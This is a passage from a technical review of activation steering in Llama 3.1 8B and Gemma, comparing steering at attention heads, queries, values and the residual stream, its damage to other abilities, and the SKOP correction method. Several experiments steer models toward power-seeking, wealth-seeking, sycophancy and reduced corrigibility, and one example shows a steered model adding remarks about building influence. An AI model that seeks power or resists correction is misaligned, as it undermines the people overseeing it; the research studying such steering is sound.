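The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The percentages match a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. On that basis, steering the heads reduced abandoned answers from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84 in Llama, but only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90 in Gemma, a drop that could easily be chance. Gemma's accuracy after the challenge rose more clearly, but by the same arithmetic, over half of that gain came from the model correcting answers that were initially wrong.

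Steering MLPs could also make the text incoherent. Genadi and colleagues steered one, two and four MLP layers in Llama at the same strength. With one layer, accuracy after the challenge rose from 37.2% to 41.5%. With four, it fell to 36.0%, and accuracy before the challenge fell from 51.8% to 41.5%. Steering several layers often produced repetitive or meaningless answers, such as "Most likely, but lemmas and leavers..." and "Einstein, but Einstein...". However, steering four layers at the same strength applies far more steering in total than steering one, so the amount of steering may matter as much as where it is applied.

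The choice of vector may also have put the residual stream at a disadvantage. A probe on thousands of entries can reach nearly perfect accuracy using information that later layers don't use, and its weights would then be a poor steering direction. Li and colleagues found mean differences more effective than probe weights even within heads. Genadi and colleagues did not try mean differences at any site, so their results don't show how CAA would have compared. The head experiments also had an extra setting to tune, the number of heads.

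Steering heads in Llama amounts to adding fixed vectors to the residual stream, so its advantage over steering the stream directly must come from the choice of vectors and the layers where they are added. Gemma 3 normalises the attention output before adding it to the stream, so the equivalence is not exact there.

Genadi and colleagues tried the best head settings on two other question sets, where the benefit was smaller. In Gemma, the sycophancy rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions. In Llama, it fell by 5 to 7 points on each set, and the system prompt did about as well on MMLU.

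The useful heads also depend on the behaviour. Only about a third of the 32 best heads for sycophancy in Gemma were among the 32 best for truthfulness. Within heads, the steering directions for the two behaviours pointed slightly against each other on average, with a cosine similarity of $-0.22$. Steering towards truthfulness made answers more accurate but did not stop the model from abandoning correct ones.

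Genadi and colleagues examined where the sycophancy heads attend to explain why steering them works. While the model generated its second answer, these heads attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while other heads spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. They suggest that steering reduces attention to the objection. But they add their vector after the head has computed its attention weights, so it can't change where that head attends at that token. It can offset what the head writes to the residual stream and affect attention in later layers. To reduce the head's own attention to the objection, they would have to steer its queries.

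## Steering all heads compared with steering the residual stream

Most comparisons between sites steer many heads, often all of them, and their results are much less favourable to heads than those from steering a few selected heads. The two broadest comparisons both use Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Torop and colleagues compared the effectiveness of ten methods, and Luo and colleagues tested several of the same methods on unrelated tasks as well.

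### Efficacy at different sites

Torop and colleagues steered both models towards and away from power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (here, willingness to accept a change to the model's goals). GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 4. On TruthfulQA, they measured multiple-choice accuracy and the share of open-ended answers that were both true and informative. These two measures bring the total to eight per model.

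For the three behaviours, they first found the largest strength at which no more than 3% of responses were ungrammatical or incoherent. They then chose the strength up to that maximum that gave the best behaviour score. This is better than most designs because every method has the same limit on ungrammatical or incoherent responses. For TruthfulQA, they chose the strength with the best score and set no separate limit.

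The table compares CAA, which steers the residual stream, with ITI, which steers head outputs. Lower is better when suppressing a behaviour.

| Measure | Llama, unsteered | Llama, CAA | Llama, ITI | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, CAA | Gemma, ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, promote | 1.83 | 2.49 | 2.62 | 1.62 | 2.57 | 2.27 |
| Power-seeking, suppress | 1.83 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 1.14 | 1.29 |
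| Wealth-seeking, promote | 1.71 | 2.11 | 2.14 | 1.56 | 2.09 | 1.87 |
| Wealth-seeking, suppress | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| Corrigibility, promote | 1.94 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 1.56 | 2.45 | 1.87 |
| Corrigibility, suppress | 1.94 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.66 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 72.0% | 81.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 46.1% | 77.0% | 67.1% | 67.5% | 79.4% | 67.5% |

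On Llama, CAA does better on four measures and ITI on four. On Gemma, CAA does better on six, ITI does better on one, and they tie on one. When Torop and colleagues tried to make Gemma less corrigible with ITI, it became slightly more corrigible.

Given how much the scores vary between test questions, the Llama differences in multiple-choice accuracy, suppressing power-seeking and promoting wealth-seeking could easily be due to chance. CAA does better on three of the remaining five. On Gemma, none of the seven differences is likely to be due to chance.

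Torop and colleagues used versions of ITI and CAA that differ somewhat from the originals. For ITI, they applied the same strength to all the selected heads instead of scaling each one separately, and they tuned the number of heads selected. The best number ranged from one to all 1,024 on Llama, and it was at least half of the model's heads in 12 of the 16 cases. CAA usually steers one layer, but the best setting here steered every layer in 11 cases.

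Results from one of these settings confirm that steering every head is equivalent to steering the attention output. On open-ended TruthfulQA with Llama, ITI did best when it steered all 1,024 heads at a strength of 1.0, and steering the attention output in every layer did best at a strength of 1.05. Each method gave 73.7% true answers, 92.6% informative answers and 67.1% answers that were both true and informative.

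CAA and ITI raised Llama's combined score on the open-ended task by making it answer more questions, not by making its answers more truthful. Without steering, 80.7% of Llama's answers were true and 65.0% were informative. CAA raised the informative share to 97.5% but lowered the true share to 78.2%, and ITI lowered the true share to 73.7%. Of the ten methods, only attention-input steering, DISCO-V (value steering) and DISCO-QV (query and value steering) raised the true share on Llama.

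### The same place with different vectors

The next table compares each of the other methods with CAA across all 16 results, eight per model.

| Site | Better than CAA | Worse than CAA | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and values (DISCO-QV) | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention input | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Values (DISCO-V) | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Queries (DISCO-Q) | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Head outputs (ITI) | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Attention output | 5 | 10 | 1 |
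| Residual stream after attention | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| MLP output | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| MLP input | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Whether steering attention works better than steering the residual stream depends on which part of attention we steer. Methods that steer values, alone or together with queries, do well. Steering only the queries or only the head outputs does worse than CAA more often than it does better.

Although DISCO-V steers values, it in effect adds a fixed vector to the head's output, as ITI does. It still beats ITI on 13 of the 16 measures, so its advantage must come from the vectors, the heads chosen and the steering strengths.

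The two vectors differ because Torop and colleagues took every mean difference at the last token of each example. A value at that token depends only on that token's residual stream. A head's output there averages the values of that token and all earlier ones, so if the head attends mostly to other tokens, its output may contain little information about the behaviour. This could explain why their simple classifiers detected the behaviours reliably in a larger share of value spaces than of head-output spaces. Grouped-query attention adds another difference, because four query heads in Llama share each value vector and steering it shifts all four outputs.

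*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares steering the outputs of attention and of the MLP before and after the model adds them to the residual stream. Torop and colleagues report that it found steering the residual stream generally more effective. But a given vector has the same effect whether it is added before or after that step, except in models with extra normalisation. Otherwise, any difference must come from tuning or from what earlier layers contribute to a vector recorded in the stream.

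The results from Torop and colleagues support Im and Li's finding for the MLP but hardly for attention. On Llama, CAA and MLP-output steering add their vectors at the same point in a layer, and CAA does better on seven of eight measures. Steering the residual stream after attention does better than steering the attention output on only five of eight. Across both models, the attention comparison is close to even (nine to seven), as it was in the persona experiments by Izawa and colleagues.

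The failure of MLP-input steering is more informative because the intervention itself is different, not just the vector. It changes the input to one MLP without adding anything directly to the residual stream. Even after tuning, it never moved a behaviour score by more than 0.1 in the intended direction. Attention-input steering also changes the input to one sublayer, but it outperformed CAA on most measures.

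For these behaviours, changing what attention reads is enough to steer the model, but changing what the MLP reads is not. In the refusal experiments by Cheng and colleagues, removing the vector's direct contribution to the MLPs sharply weakened steering. These results are compatible because a path can be necessary for steering without being sufficient, and the experiments also tested different behaviours.

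### Why query and value strengths should be separate

Attention-input steering does well, but it can't steer queries and values at different strengths. Torop and colleagues prove in their second proposition that it is equivalent to steering both at the same strength.

If we again leave out rotary embeddings, and use $r_q = rW_q$ and $r_v = rW_v$ as before, a head steered with separate strengths outputs

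$$\tilde o_i = \sum_j \tilde\alpha_{ij}(\lambda_q)\, v_j + \lambda_v r_v, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{ij}(\lambda_q) = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\, e^{\lambda_q r_q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d'}}}{\sum_{j'} \alpha_{ij'}\, e^{\lambda_q r_q \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d'}}}$$

The query strength $\lambda_q$ controls how far attention moves, and the value strength $\lambda_v$ controls the size of the fixed vector the head adds. DISCO-QV sets the two strengths separately and can use a different set of heads for each.

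The restriction matters because queries can be steered much more strongly than values. Torop and colleagues compared the largest usable strength when steering every head or every layer. This was the strength at which 3% of responses became incoherent for the three behaviours, and the strength with the best score for TruthfulQA. Across all 16 combinations of model and measure, the limit for queries was 3 to 8 times higher than for the attention input. The limit for values was about the same as for the attention input.

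If the values can take a strength of 0.5 and the queries can take 3, attention-input steering must stop near 0.5, a sixth of the available query strength. The best attention-input strength for promoting corrigibility in Llama was 0.21. DISCO-QV used 1.49 for the queries and 0.17 for the values, and raised the score from 2.99 to 3.49. In Gemma, the score rose from 3.03 to 3.61. DISCO-QV beat attention-input steering on 14 of the 16 measures.

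Some of that advantage may come from extra tuning. Torop and colleagues first tuned DISCO-Q and DISCO-V separately, then searched again over pairs of strengths. DISCO-QV also steers selected heads, while attention-input steering always acts on whole layers. The researchers partly addressed this second difference by testing DISCO-QV on all heads for corrigibility. It still beat attention-input steering, and selecting heads improved it further.

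A higher limit on query strength doesn't mean that steering queries is safer, because the same numerical strength can have a much weaker effect when applied to queries. Even with its higher limit, DISCO-Q was less effective than CAA on 10 of 16 measures. The limit also reflects only whether the text stays grammatical and coherent. Torop and colleagues did not test whether the model could still do unrelated tasks.

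### What happens to other abilities

Luo and colleagues did test this. They steered towards the same three behaviours and towards truthfulness, using mean-difference vectors at every layer and, for methods that steer heads, in every head. For each behaviour, they chose the strength with the best steering score and used it in four unrelated tests: IFBench (instruction following), the harder part of ARC (science), HellaSwag (commonsense) and GSM8K (maths).

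The table gives the Llama results for the methods not designed to limit damage. The behaviour score is the mean for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility. The last column is the mean of the four unrelated tests, and each test score is an average over the four steering tasks.

| Method | Behaviour score (1–4) | TruthfulQA | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
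| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 | 59.6 |
| CAA | 2.46 | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 | 20.3 |
| ITI, all heads | 2.44 | 66.8 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 45.2 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| Query steering (DISCO-Q) | 2.61 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 | 26.6 |
| Attention-input steering | 2.72 | 81.6 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 35.5 | 10.2 | 16.9 |

Every method severely damaged the model's other abilities. CAA reduced mean utility by about two thirds, and ITI and query steering reduced it by more than half. Attention-input steering gave the highest behaviour score and did the most damage. Steering attention instead of the residual stream therefore doesn't by itself protect other abilities.

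DISCO-Q steers queries and acts only through attention weights, so all of its damage must start there, even if later layers make it worse. Rerouting attention can therefore destroy most of a model's accuracy without any direct change to the other quantities that Luo and colleagues list for the residual stream. We can't tell from this result how much of CAA's damage starts the same way.

On Gemma, the case for attention is weaker still.

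| Method | Behaviour score (1–4) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.58 | 67.5 | 79.0 | 57.0 |
| CAA | 2.38 | 79.3 | 16.8 | 21.7 |
| ITI, all heads | 1.97 | 67.6 | 18.2 | 24.6 |
| Query steering (DISCO-Q) | 2.15 | 75.7 | 20.4 | 24.8 |
| Attention-input steering | 2.49 | 90.2 | 9.6 | 15.7 |

ITI and query steering kept only about three points more utility than CAA, and both steered less strongly than CAA. Luo and colleagues rank all the steering methods they tested on every steering and utility measure, then average the ranks. Of the four methods here, CAA has the worst average rank on Llama and the best on Gemma.

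Dividing the utility lost by the gain in behaviour score roughly accounts for differences in efficacy. On Llama, a gain of 0.1 came with a loss of 4.2 points of utility for query steering, 4.8 for attention-input steering, 5.4 for ITI and 6.2 for CAA. On Gemma, CAA had the smallest loss at 4.4 points, followed by attention-input steering at 4.5, query steering at 5.6 and ITI at 8.3. These ratios assume that damage grows in proportion to efficacy, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but they are enough to show that the results don't support a consistent ranking of sites.

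### Limits of the comparison

The largest problem is how Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength. They tuned it for behaviour alone, without accounting for damage to the model. The table therefore shows one point for each method, and the points are at different levels of efficacy.

Comparing sites at the strength that gives each its best behaviour score can mislead. Suppose, as a made-up example, that steering at site A gives behaviour scores of 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8 at three strengths, with accuracy on other tasks of 50%, 40% and 15%. Site B gives scores of 2.2 and 2.5, with accuracy of 40% and 25%, and can't go higher. Site A does less damage at both scores the sites share, but B looks safer if we compare them at their best scores, where accuracy is 15% at A and 25% at B. The same could be true of attention-input steering, which had both the highest behaviour scores and the lowest utility.

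Some of the scores are also too low to compare. ARC and HellaSwag questions generally have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. CAA scored 25.0% on ARC and 27.5% on HellaSwag. Attention-input steering scored 15.8% on ARC, which suggests that many responses didn't contain a usable answer. We can't tell from scores this low whether the model has lost the ability to answer science questions or is writing about something else. A method that does slightly less damage when scores are near chance might do much less, or much more, at a steering strength people would use.

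The "all heads" setting is a poor test of ITI, because ITI was designed to steer only selected heads. The comparison may also be unfair to CAA, because Luo and colleagues added its vector at every layer instead of at one. Each added vector stays in the residual stream as later layers add more, so the total shift can build up through the model.

On Llama, Luo and colleagues' steering scores for these four methods are all within 0.07 of those that Torop and colleagues reported on the four-point scale, even though the two groups describe different settings. When promoting wealth-seeking with ITI, for example, Torop and colleagues steered 16 heads and Luo and colleagues steered all 1,024, but both got 2.14. The number of heads may matter little for efficacy once the strength is tuned, or the two groups' settings may have been more alike than their descriptions suggest.

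The GSM8K scores also have sampling error, because Luo and colleagues used only 100 questions. In a single run, an accuracy of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Averaging over four steering tasks reduces this only somewhat, because the questions are the same each time. The fall from 75.2% to between 10% and 23% is far too large to be noise, but noise could explain the difference between ITI (20.6%) and query steering (22.5%).

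Averaging can also hide large differences between behaviours. In a separate test on Llama, Luo and colleagues steered the queries towards power-seeking at a strength of 5, and GSM8K accuracy was 53%. The table's average of 22.5% must therefore include some vectors or strengths that lowered accuracy much more.

### Other measurements of side effects

Steering does not always cause this collapse in reasoning. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures how steering one safety-related behaviour changes others, which it calls entanglement. Entanglement with reasoning was below 2% in every case. The largest side effects were on social behaviours and normative judgements.

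The side effects depended heavily on which behavior was steered. Steering refusal caused substantial side effects almost everywhere except on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Steering that successfully reduced hallucination usually had small side effects. But for one type of hallucination, steering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B caused large swings in implicit bias and political views, especially without a filter based on KL divergence, which measures how far steering changes the model's predictions.

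These results may be compatible with the near-total loss of maths ability that Luo and colleagues found, because the two tests measure different abilities. GPQA is so hard that small models score only slightly above chance even before steering, so they have little accuracy to lose. GSM8K requires several correct steps in a row, each using numbers from the prompt. Differences in steering strength probably matter too, because a filter that excludes large changes in the model's predictions would rule out many of the settings that a search for maximum efficacy would choose.

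The most recent evidence supports comparing methods across a range of strengths. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) introduces SteerScope, a test suite that measures efficacy along with side effects on language quality, task performance, safety and reliability. Efficacy and side effects generally both rose as strength increased. Of the steering methods that had beaten the suite's baseline on earlier benchmarks, none achieved higher efficacy than that baseline in SteerScope without more side effects overall, at least under the default way of combining the measures.

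### What a fair test would hold equal

Most published comparisons record a new vector at each site and add it back there, so the vector and the site change together. A fair test would first separate their effects, which two experiments could do.

In one experiment, researchers could take vectors from the residual stream, the attention output, the values and the head outputs, project them into the stream where necessary, and rescale them to the same length. They would then add each vector at the same point, just after attention in a given layer. Differences in the results would show which recording site gives the best vector.

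The other would keep one vector and change which parts of the model receive it. Researchers could take a vector $r$ from the residual stream and add it to the whole stream, only to the next layer's attention input, or only to that layer's MLP input. They could also add $rW_q$ to the queries alone or $rW_v$ to the values alone. They would need to rescale $r$ for each token wherever it enters after normalisation, so that each part receives the same shift as it would from the stream. This would test Luo and colleagues' explanation directly by showing how much harm comes from changing several quantities at once and how much from changing each one alone.

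Both experiments should use the same layers and the same tokens. Comparing the effect of steering every layer at one site with that of steering a single layer at another tells us little about the sites. The choice of tokens can matter just as much, as Bao and colleagues found when they steered only a few prompt tokens. *SteeringSafety* predicts that adding a CAA vector only after the instruction would narrow its side effects, though it might also weaken the effect on the target.

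Researchers should also compare the methods at equal efficacy. For each method, they should test a range of strengths, plot utility against the behaviour score, and compare results at the same score, including moderate scores where the model still works. They should measure coherence separately, because methods held to the same limit on incoherent text, like the one Torop and colleagues used, can still damage reasoning by different amounts. Each method should also get a similar amount of tuning, since separate strengths for queries and values, or an adjustable number of heads, give researchers more chances to find a good setting.

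The utility tests need enough questions to detect the differences that matter. At an accuracy near 60%, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 10 points either way, while the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions gives less than 3. Scoring the format separately from the answer would help distinguish a model that can't solve a problem from one that solves it but gives the answer in the wrong format.

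Finally, the tests should cover behaviours that seem unrelated to the target. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, so checking that a vector points away from other known directions is a poor substitute for measuring what it does. The paper also proposes a way to predict, before steering, which side effects will be largest. This could help researchers decide what to measure when testing everything is impractical.

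## Correcting a steering vector in query space

Query-space steering can only do damage by first changing where some heads attend. Luo and colleagues propose Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), a rule for identifying harmful changes in attention and removing the part of the steering vector that causes them.

### Focus tokens and tail tokens

Most heads give most of their attention to a few tokens. Luo and colleagues define a head's focus tokens as the smallest set of tokens that receives at least 80% of its attention, and call the rest tail tokens. If a head gives five tokens 50%, 25%, 12%, 8% and 5% of its attention, the first three are focus tokens.

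To see which tokens these are in practice, they ran the unsteered model on 4,000 calibration prompts, 1,000 each from GSM8K, Alpaca (general instructions), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and NarrativeQA (reading comprehension). In a context of about 250 tokens, a head typically had fewer than 30 focus tokens, and this number stayed small as prompts got longer.

Let $M$ be the share of attention on the focus tokens. The softmax gives its odds as

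$$\frac{M}{1-M} = \frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{focus}} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{tail}} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Suppose steering lowers every focus token's score by 1 relative to every tail token's. The ratio of attention on focus tokens to attention on tail tokens falls by a factor of $e$, so a head that gave its focus tokens 80% of its attention now gives them 60%.

Shifts of this size were common. Luo and colleagues steered the queries towards power-seeking at a strength of 4 and compared $M$ with and without steering for every head at every generated token. In 31% of cases, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention, and in 10% they lost at least 25. Both the losses and the damage to utility grew with steering strength.

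### The first attempt

The simplest correction is to prevent steering from changing attention. A vector added to a query has no effect on attention if it is at right angles to every difference between keys. Real keys vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so Luo and colleagues enforced this condition only approximately.

For each head, they subtracted the mean key from every key and computed the covariance matrix of the results. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, which we can rank by how much the keys vary along them. With the first $p$ eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $U$, the corrected vector is

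$$\tilde r_q = (I - UU^\top)\, r_q$$

This subtracts the part of $r_q$ that lies along those $p$ directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

The correction protected utility but nearly eliminated steering on TruthfulQA, even when the removed directions held only 20% of the variance in the keys. Some loss was inevitable, but such a large loss is surprising, so the vector must have worked mainly through the few directions along which keys vary most.

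### The SKOP algorithm

SKOP uses the same kind of projection but chooses the directions differently. It looks for those that change the balance between focus and tail tokens, and it corrects only some heads:

1. Run the unsteered model on the calibration prompts, and split the tokens into focus and tail for each head at each step.
2. Sample pairs of a focus token $i$ and a tail token $j$, take the difference between their keys, $\Delta k_{ij} = k_i - k_j$, and average the outer products to get the second-moment matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta k_{ij}\,\Delta k_{ij}^\top\right]$.
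3. Find the smallest number of leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ that hold 90% of its energy, which is the sum of its eigenvalues.
4. Score each head's risk, as defined below, and select the 20% with the highest scores.
5. In the selected heads, remove the leading eigenvectors from the steering vector. In all other heads, use the original vector.

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much a steering vector disturbs the gaps between focus and tail scores. Adding $\lambda r_q$ to the query changes one gap by $\lambda\, r_q\cdot\Delta k_{ij}/\sqrt{d'}$, so the mean squared change is

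$$\frac{\lambda^2}{d'}\; r_q^\top\, \Sigma\, r_q$$

For a vector of fixed length, this is largest when the vector points along the first eigenvector. Squaring discards the sign, so SKOP also removes components that would move attention towards the focus tokens.

The risk score is the same quantity without the strength and the length of the vector:

$$R = \frac{r_q^\top\, \Sigma\, r_q}{\lVert r_q\rVert^2}$$

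Most heads scored near zero, and only the top 10% to 20% scored much higher. In a test on TruthfulQA, correcting 10% of the heads recovered most of the lost utility. Correcting more than about 20% gave no further benefit and made steering slightly weaker.

High-risk heads are also useful for steering. Luo and colleagues compared them with the heads that earlier methods choose, whose activations best separate examples with and without the behaviour. Steering only the high-risk heads changed the behaviour more but also did more damage. Avoiding them would therefore rule out some of the most effective heads to steer.

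Calibrating Llama 3.1 8B took under five minutes on one GPU. The matrices depend only on the model, so we can reuse them for any behaviour and compute each corrected vector before the model runs.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a head's keys have two entries. The focus token has key $(4, 0)$, and two tail tokens, A and B, have keys $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The query is $(0.75, 0)$. For simplicity, we leave out the division by $\sqrt{d'}$ and set the steering strength to 1. The scores are 3, 0 and 0, which give the focus token 91% of the attention.

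The two key differences are $(4, -1)$ and $(4, 1)$. Averaging their outer products gives

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}16 & -4\\ -4 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}16 & 4\\ 4 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}16 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first direction holds 16/17 (94%) of the energy, so SKOP removes only that direction. This changes a steering vector of $(-1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$.

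| Vector added to the query | Score shifts (focus, A, B) | Focus | Tail A | Tail B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 90.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Original, $(-1, 1)$ | −4, +1, −1 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| Corrected, $(0, 1)$ | 0, +1, −1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

The original vector takes most of the attention away from the focus token. The corrected vector leaves nearly all of that attention in place, and A still gets about seven times as much attention as B.

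The example also shows why Luo and colleagues use the second moment instead of the covariance. Computing the covariance would subtract the mean difference, $(4, 0)$, first and leave $(0, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The rule would then remove the second direction and keep the first, which is the harmful one.

### Results on Llama and Gemma

Luo and colleagues tested SKOP on the same steering and utility tasks as the uncorrected methods. The first three rows of the table are scores from 1 to 4, and the others are percentages.

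| Measure | Llama, unsteered | Llama, DISCO-Q | Llama, SKOP | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, DISCO-Q | Gemma, SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.25 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 1.56 | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 1.56 | 2.66 | 2.72 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 67.5 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| IFBench | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 | 19.8 | 10.5 | 18.0 |
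| ARC | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 31.8 | 56.5 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 | 70.2 | 36.6 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 | 79.0 | 20.4 | 66.4 |

On Llama, SKOP steered almost exactly as strongly as DISCO-Q, so unequal efficacy doesn't distort the comparison between them. The average loss on the four utility tests fell from 33 points to 4 on Llama and from 32 points to 7 on Gemma. SKOP had the best average rank of all the steering methods on both models.

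The corrected vector still has the weaknesses of query steering, because removing part of a vector can't add an effect that the vector lacked. On Llama, SKOP scored 11 points lower than CAA on TruthfulQA. SADI, a method that scales selected entries of the head outputs according to the input, scored 75.9% on TruthfulQA and kept an average of 45% on the utility tests, compared with 55% for SKOP. Someone who cares mainly about truthfulness might reasonably prefer SADI.

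Efficacy results were similar on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which is scored without a language model as a judge. SKOP reached 84.2% on Llama and 86.4% on Gemma, within half a point of DISCO-Q on both. As steering towards wealth-seeking or corrigibility got stronger, average utility stayed fairly stable with SKOP, but without correction it fell almost to zero at the highest strengths. SKOP's highest steering score was only slightly lower than that of uncorrected steering.

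The Gemma results are inconsistent. In the main comparison, uncorrected query steering raises power-seeking to only 1.93, so the corrected vector steers about twice as strongly as the original. In a separate analysis of the energy threshold, the uncorrected vector scores 2.61, which would mean SKOP keeps only about 64% of the gain in power-seeking. SKOP's utility scores are also identical in the two analyses, although the first averages over four steering tasks and the second covers only power-seeking. The claim that SKOP keeps nearly all of the steering effect is therefore much better supported on Llama than on Gemma.

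### Maths problems with the numbers ignored

Luo and colleagues saw the damage when they steered Llama's queries towards power-seeking at a strength of 5 and gave it 100 GSM8K questions. In one question, a pizza delivery costs \$15 and the customer wants to add a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that it couldn't solve the problem because the question didn't give the cost of the pizza.

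They counted how often the model falsely claimed that information was missing, and scored the same responses for power-seeking.

| Measure | No steering | DISCO-Q | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 75% | 53% | 70% |
| False claims of missing information | 0% | 11% | 1% |
| Power-seeking (1–4) | 1.15 | 2.50 | 2.43 |

With SKOP, the model correctly answered \$18, then added that precise financial transactions help build influence and wealth. So the correction doesn't work by switching off steering on maths questions.

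The difference in accuracy between SKOP and DISCO-Q is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 questions. But at least half of the 22 points that DISCO-Q lost must come from errors other than false claims of missing information. The responses suggest that the model stopped attending to the numbers in these questions, but this evidence is indirect because Luo and colleagues didn't measure attention to those numbers.

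### Retrieval from long texts

If steering pulls attention away from important tokens, it should be especially harmful when the model needs one short passage among thousands. Luo and colleagues tested this with a task from the RULER benchmark, in which the model must find a planted fact in a long text. They steered Llama to put its answers in quotation marks, using the mean difference between prompts with and without that instruction.

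At 1,000 tokens, the model found the fact at least 98% of the time with every method. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 88.2% with SKOP, 72.6% with DISCO-Q and 55.7% with attention-input steering. SKOP recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost with DISCO-Q's query steering. The steering was meant to make the model put its answers in quotation marks. As the text grew, the share of answers in quotation marks fell by more than half with DISCO-Q and by less with SKOP.

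Rotary position embeddings may help explain why the correction is incomplete here, because they allow a vector to be orthogonal to the key differences at one distance but not at another. The calibration contexts averaged about 250 tokens, so they contained few of the distances that matter in a 16,000-token text.

### What the removed part does

SKOP splits the steering vector in each high-risk head into a part it keeps and a part it removes. Luo and colleagues tested each part separately on Llama, steering towards truthfulness at a strength of 4. They measured utility as mean accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K.

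| High-risk heads (20%) | Other heads (80%) | TruthfulQA | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | No steering | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Full vector | Full vector | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| No steering | Full vector | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Full vector, shortened | Full vector | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| Kept part (SKOP) | Full vector | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| Full vector | No steering | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Kept part | No steering | 53.5 | 66.9 |
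| Removed part | No steering | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| Removed part, lengthened | No steering | 52.3 | 28.2 |

When only the high-risk heads received a vector, the kept part produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its loss in utility. The removed part raised truthfulness by 1.7 points and lowered utility by 18 points. This is the strongest evidence that SKOP is a clean correction, because an explicit rule separates the two parts and most of the steering effect remains without the harmful one.

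Luo and colleagues tested whether SKOP preserves utility only because projection shortens the steering vector. They scaled the full vector in the high-risk heads down to the length it would have after projection. Steering was about as strong as with SKOP, but utility was 26 points lower, so the benefit must come from the directions SKOP removes.

The removed part can also steer the model. When lengthened to match the kept part, it produced nearly as much truthfulness but lowered utility by 45 points, compared with 6 for the kept part.

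The focus tokens in these heads lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 12% of cases with the kept part, 33% with the removed part, 48% with the full vector and 57% with the lengthened removed part. Utility fell in the same order. This supports the claim that rerouting causes the damage, although the four vectors also differ in how they move attention within each group of tokens.

When the other heads received the full vector, steering the high-risk heads with the kept part gave higher utility (62.6) than leaving them unsteered (56.6). This result is harder to explain, because the kept part lowered utility when used on its own. Half of the utility score depends on 100 maths questions, so the difference may be due to noise.

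### Which changes in attention carry the behaviour

Luo and colleagues describe SKOP as protecting the balance between focus and tail tokens while letting steering redistribute attention within the tail. Less redistribution is possible than this suggests. If a vector leaves the gap between every focus token's score and every tail token's score exactly unchanged, it must shift all the scores by the same amount, which leaves attention unchanged within the tail as well.

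An approximate correction has a similar limit. For one query, let $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ be the score shifts of a random focus token and a random tail token. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta_i - \delta_j)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{focus}}(\delta) + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{tail}}(\delta) + \left(\bar\delta_{\text{focus}} - \bar\delta_{\text{tail}}\right)^2$$

SKOP is designed to reduce the left side. The left side can't be smaller than the variance of the shifts within the tail, so a strong correction must also limit how much steering can redistribute attention within the tail. In the two-dimensional example, the corrected vector still changes both gaps, one by $-1$ and the other by $+1$, and the focus token loses about 4 points of attention.

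The remaining steering effect must therefore come from the 80% of heads that SKOP doesn't correct and from fairly small changes in the high-risk heads it does. The component tests suggest that both matter. Steering only the uncorrected heads gave a TruthfulQA score of 58.2, and adding the part of the steering that SKOP keeps in the high-risk heads raised it to 64.1.

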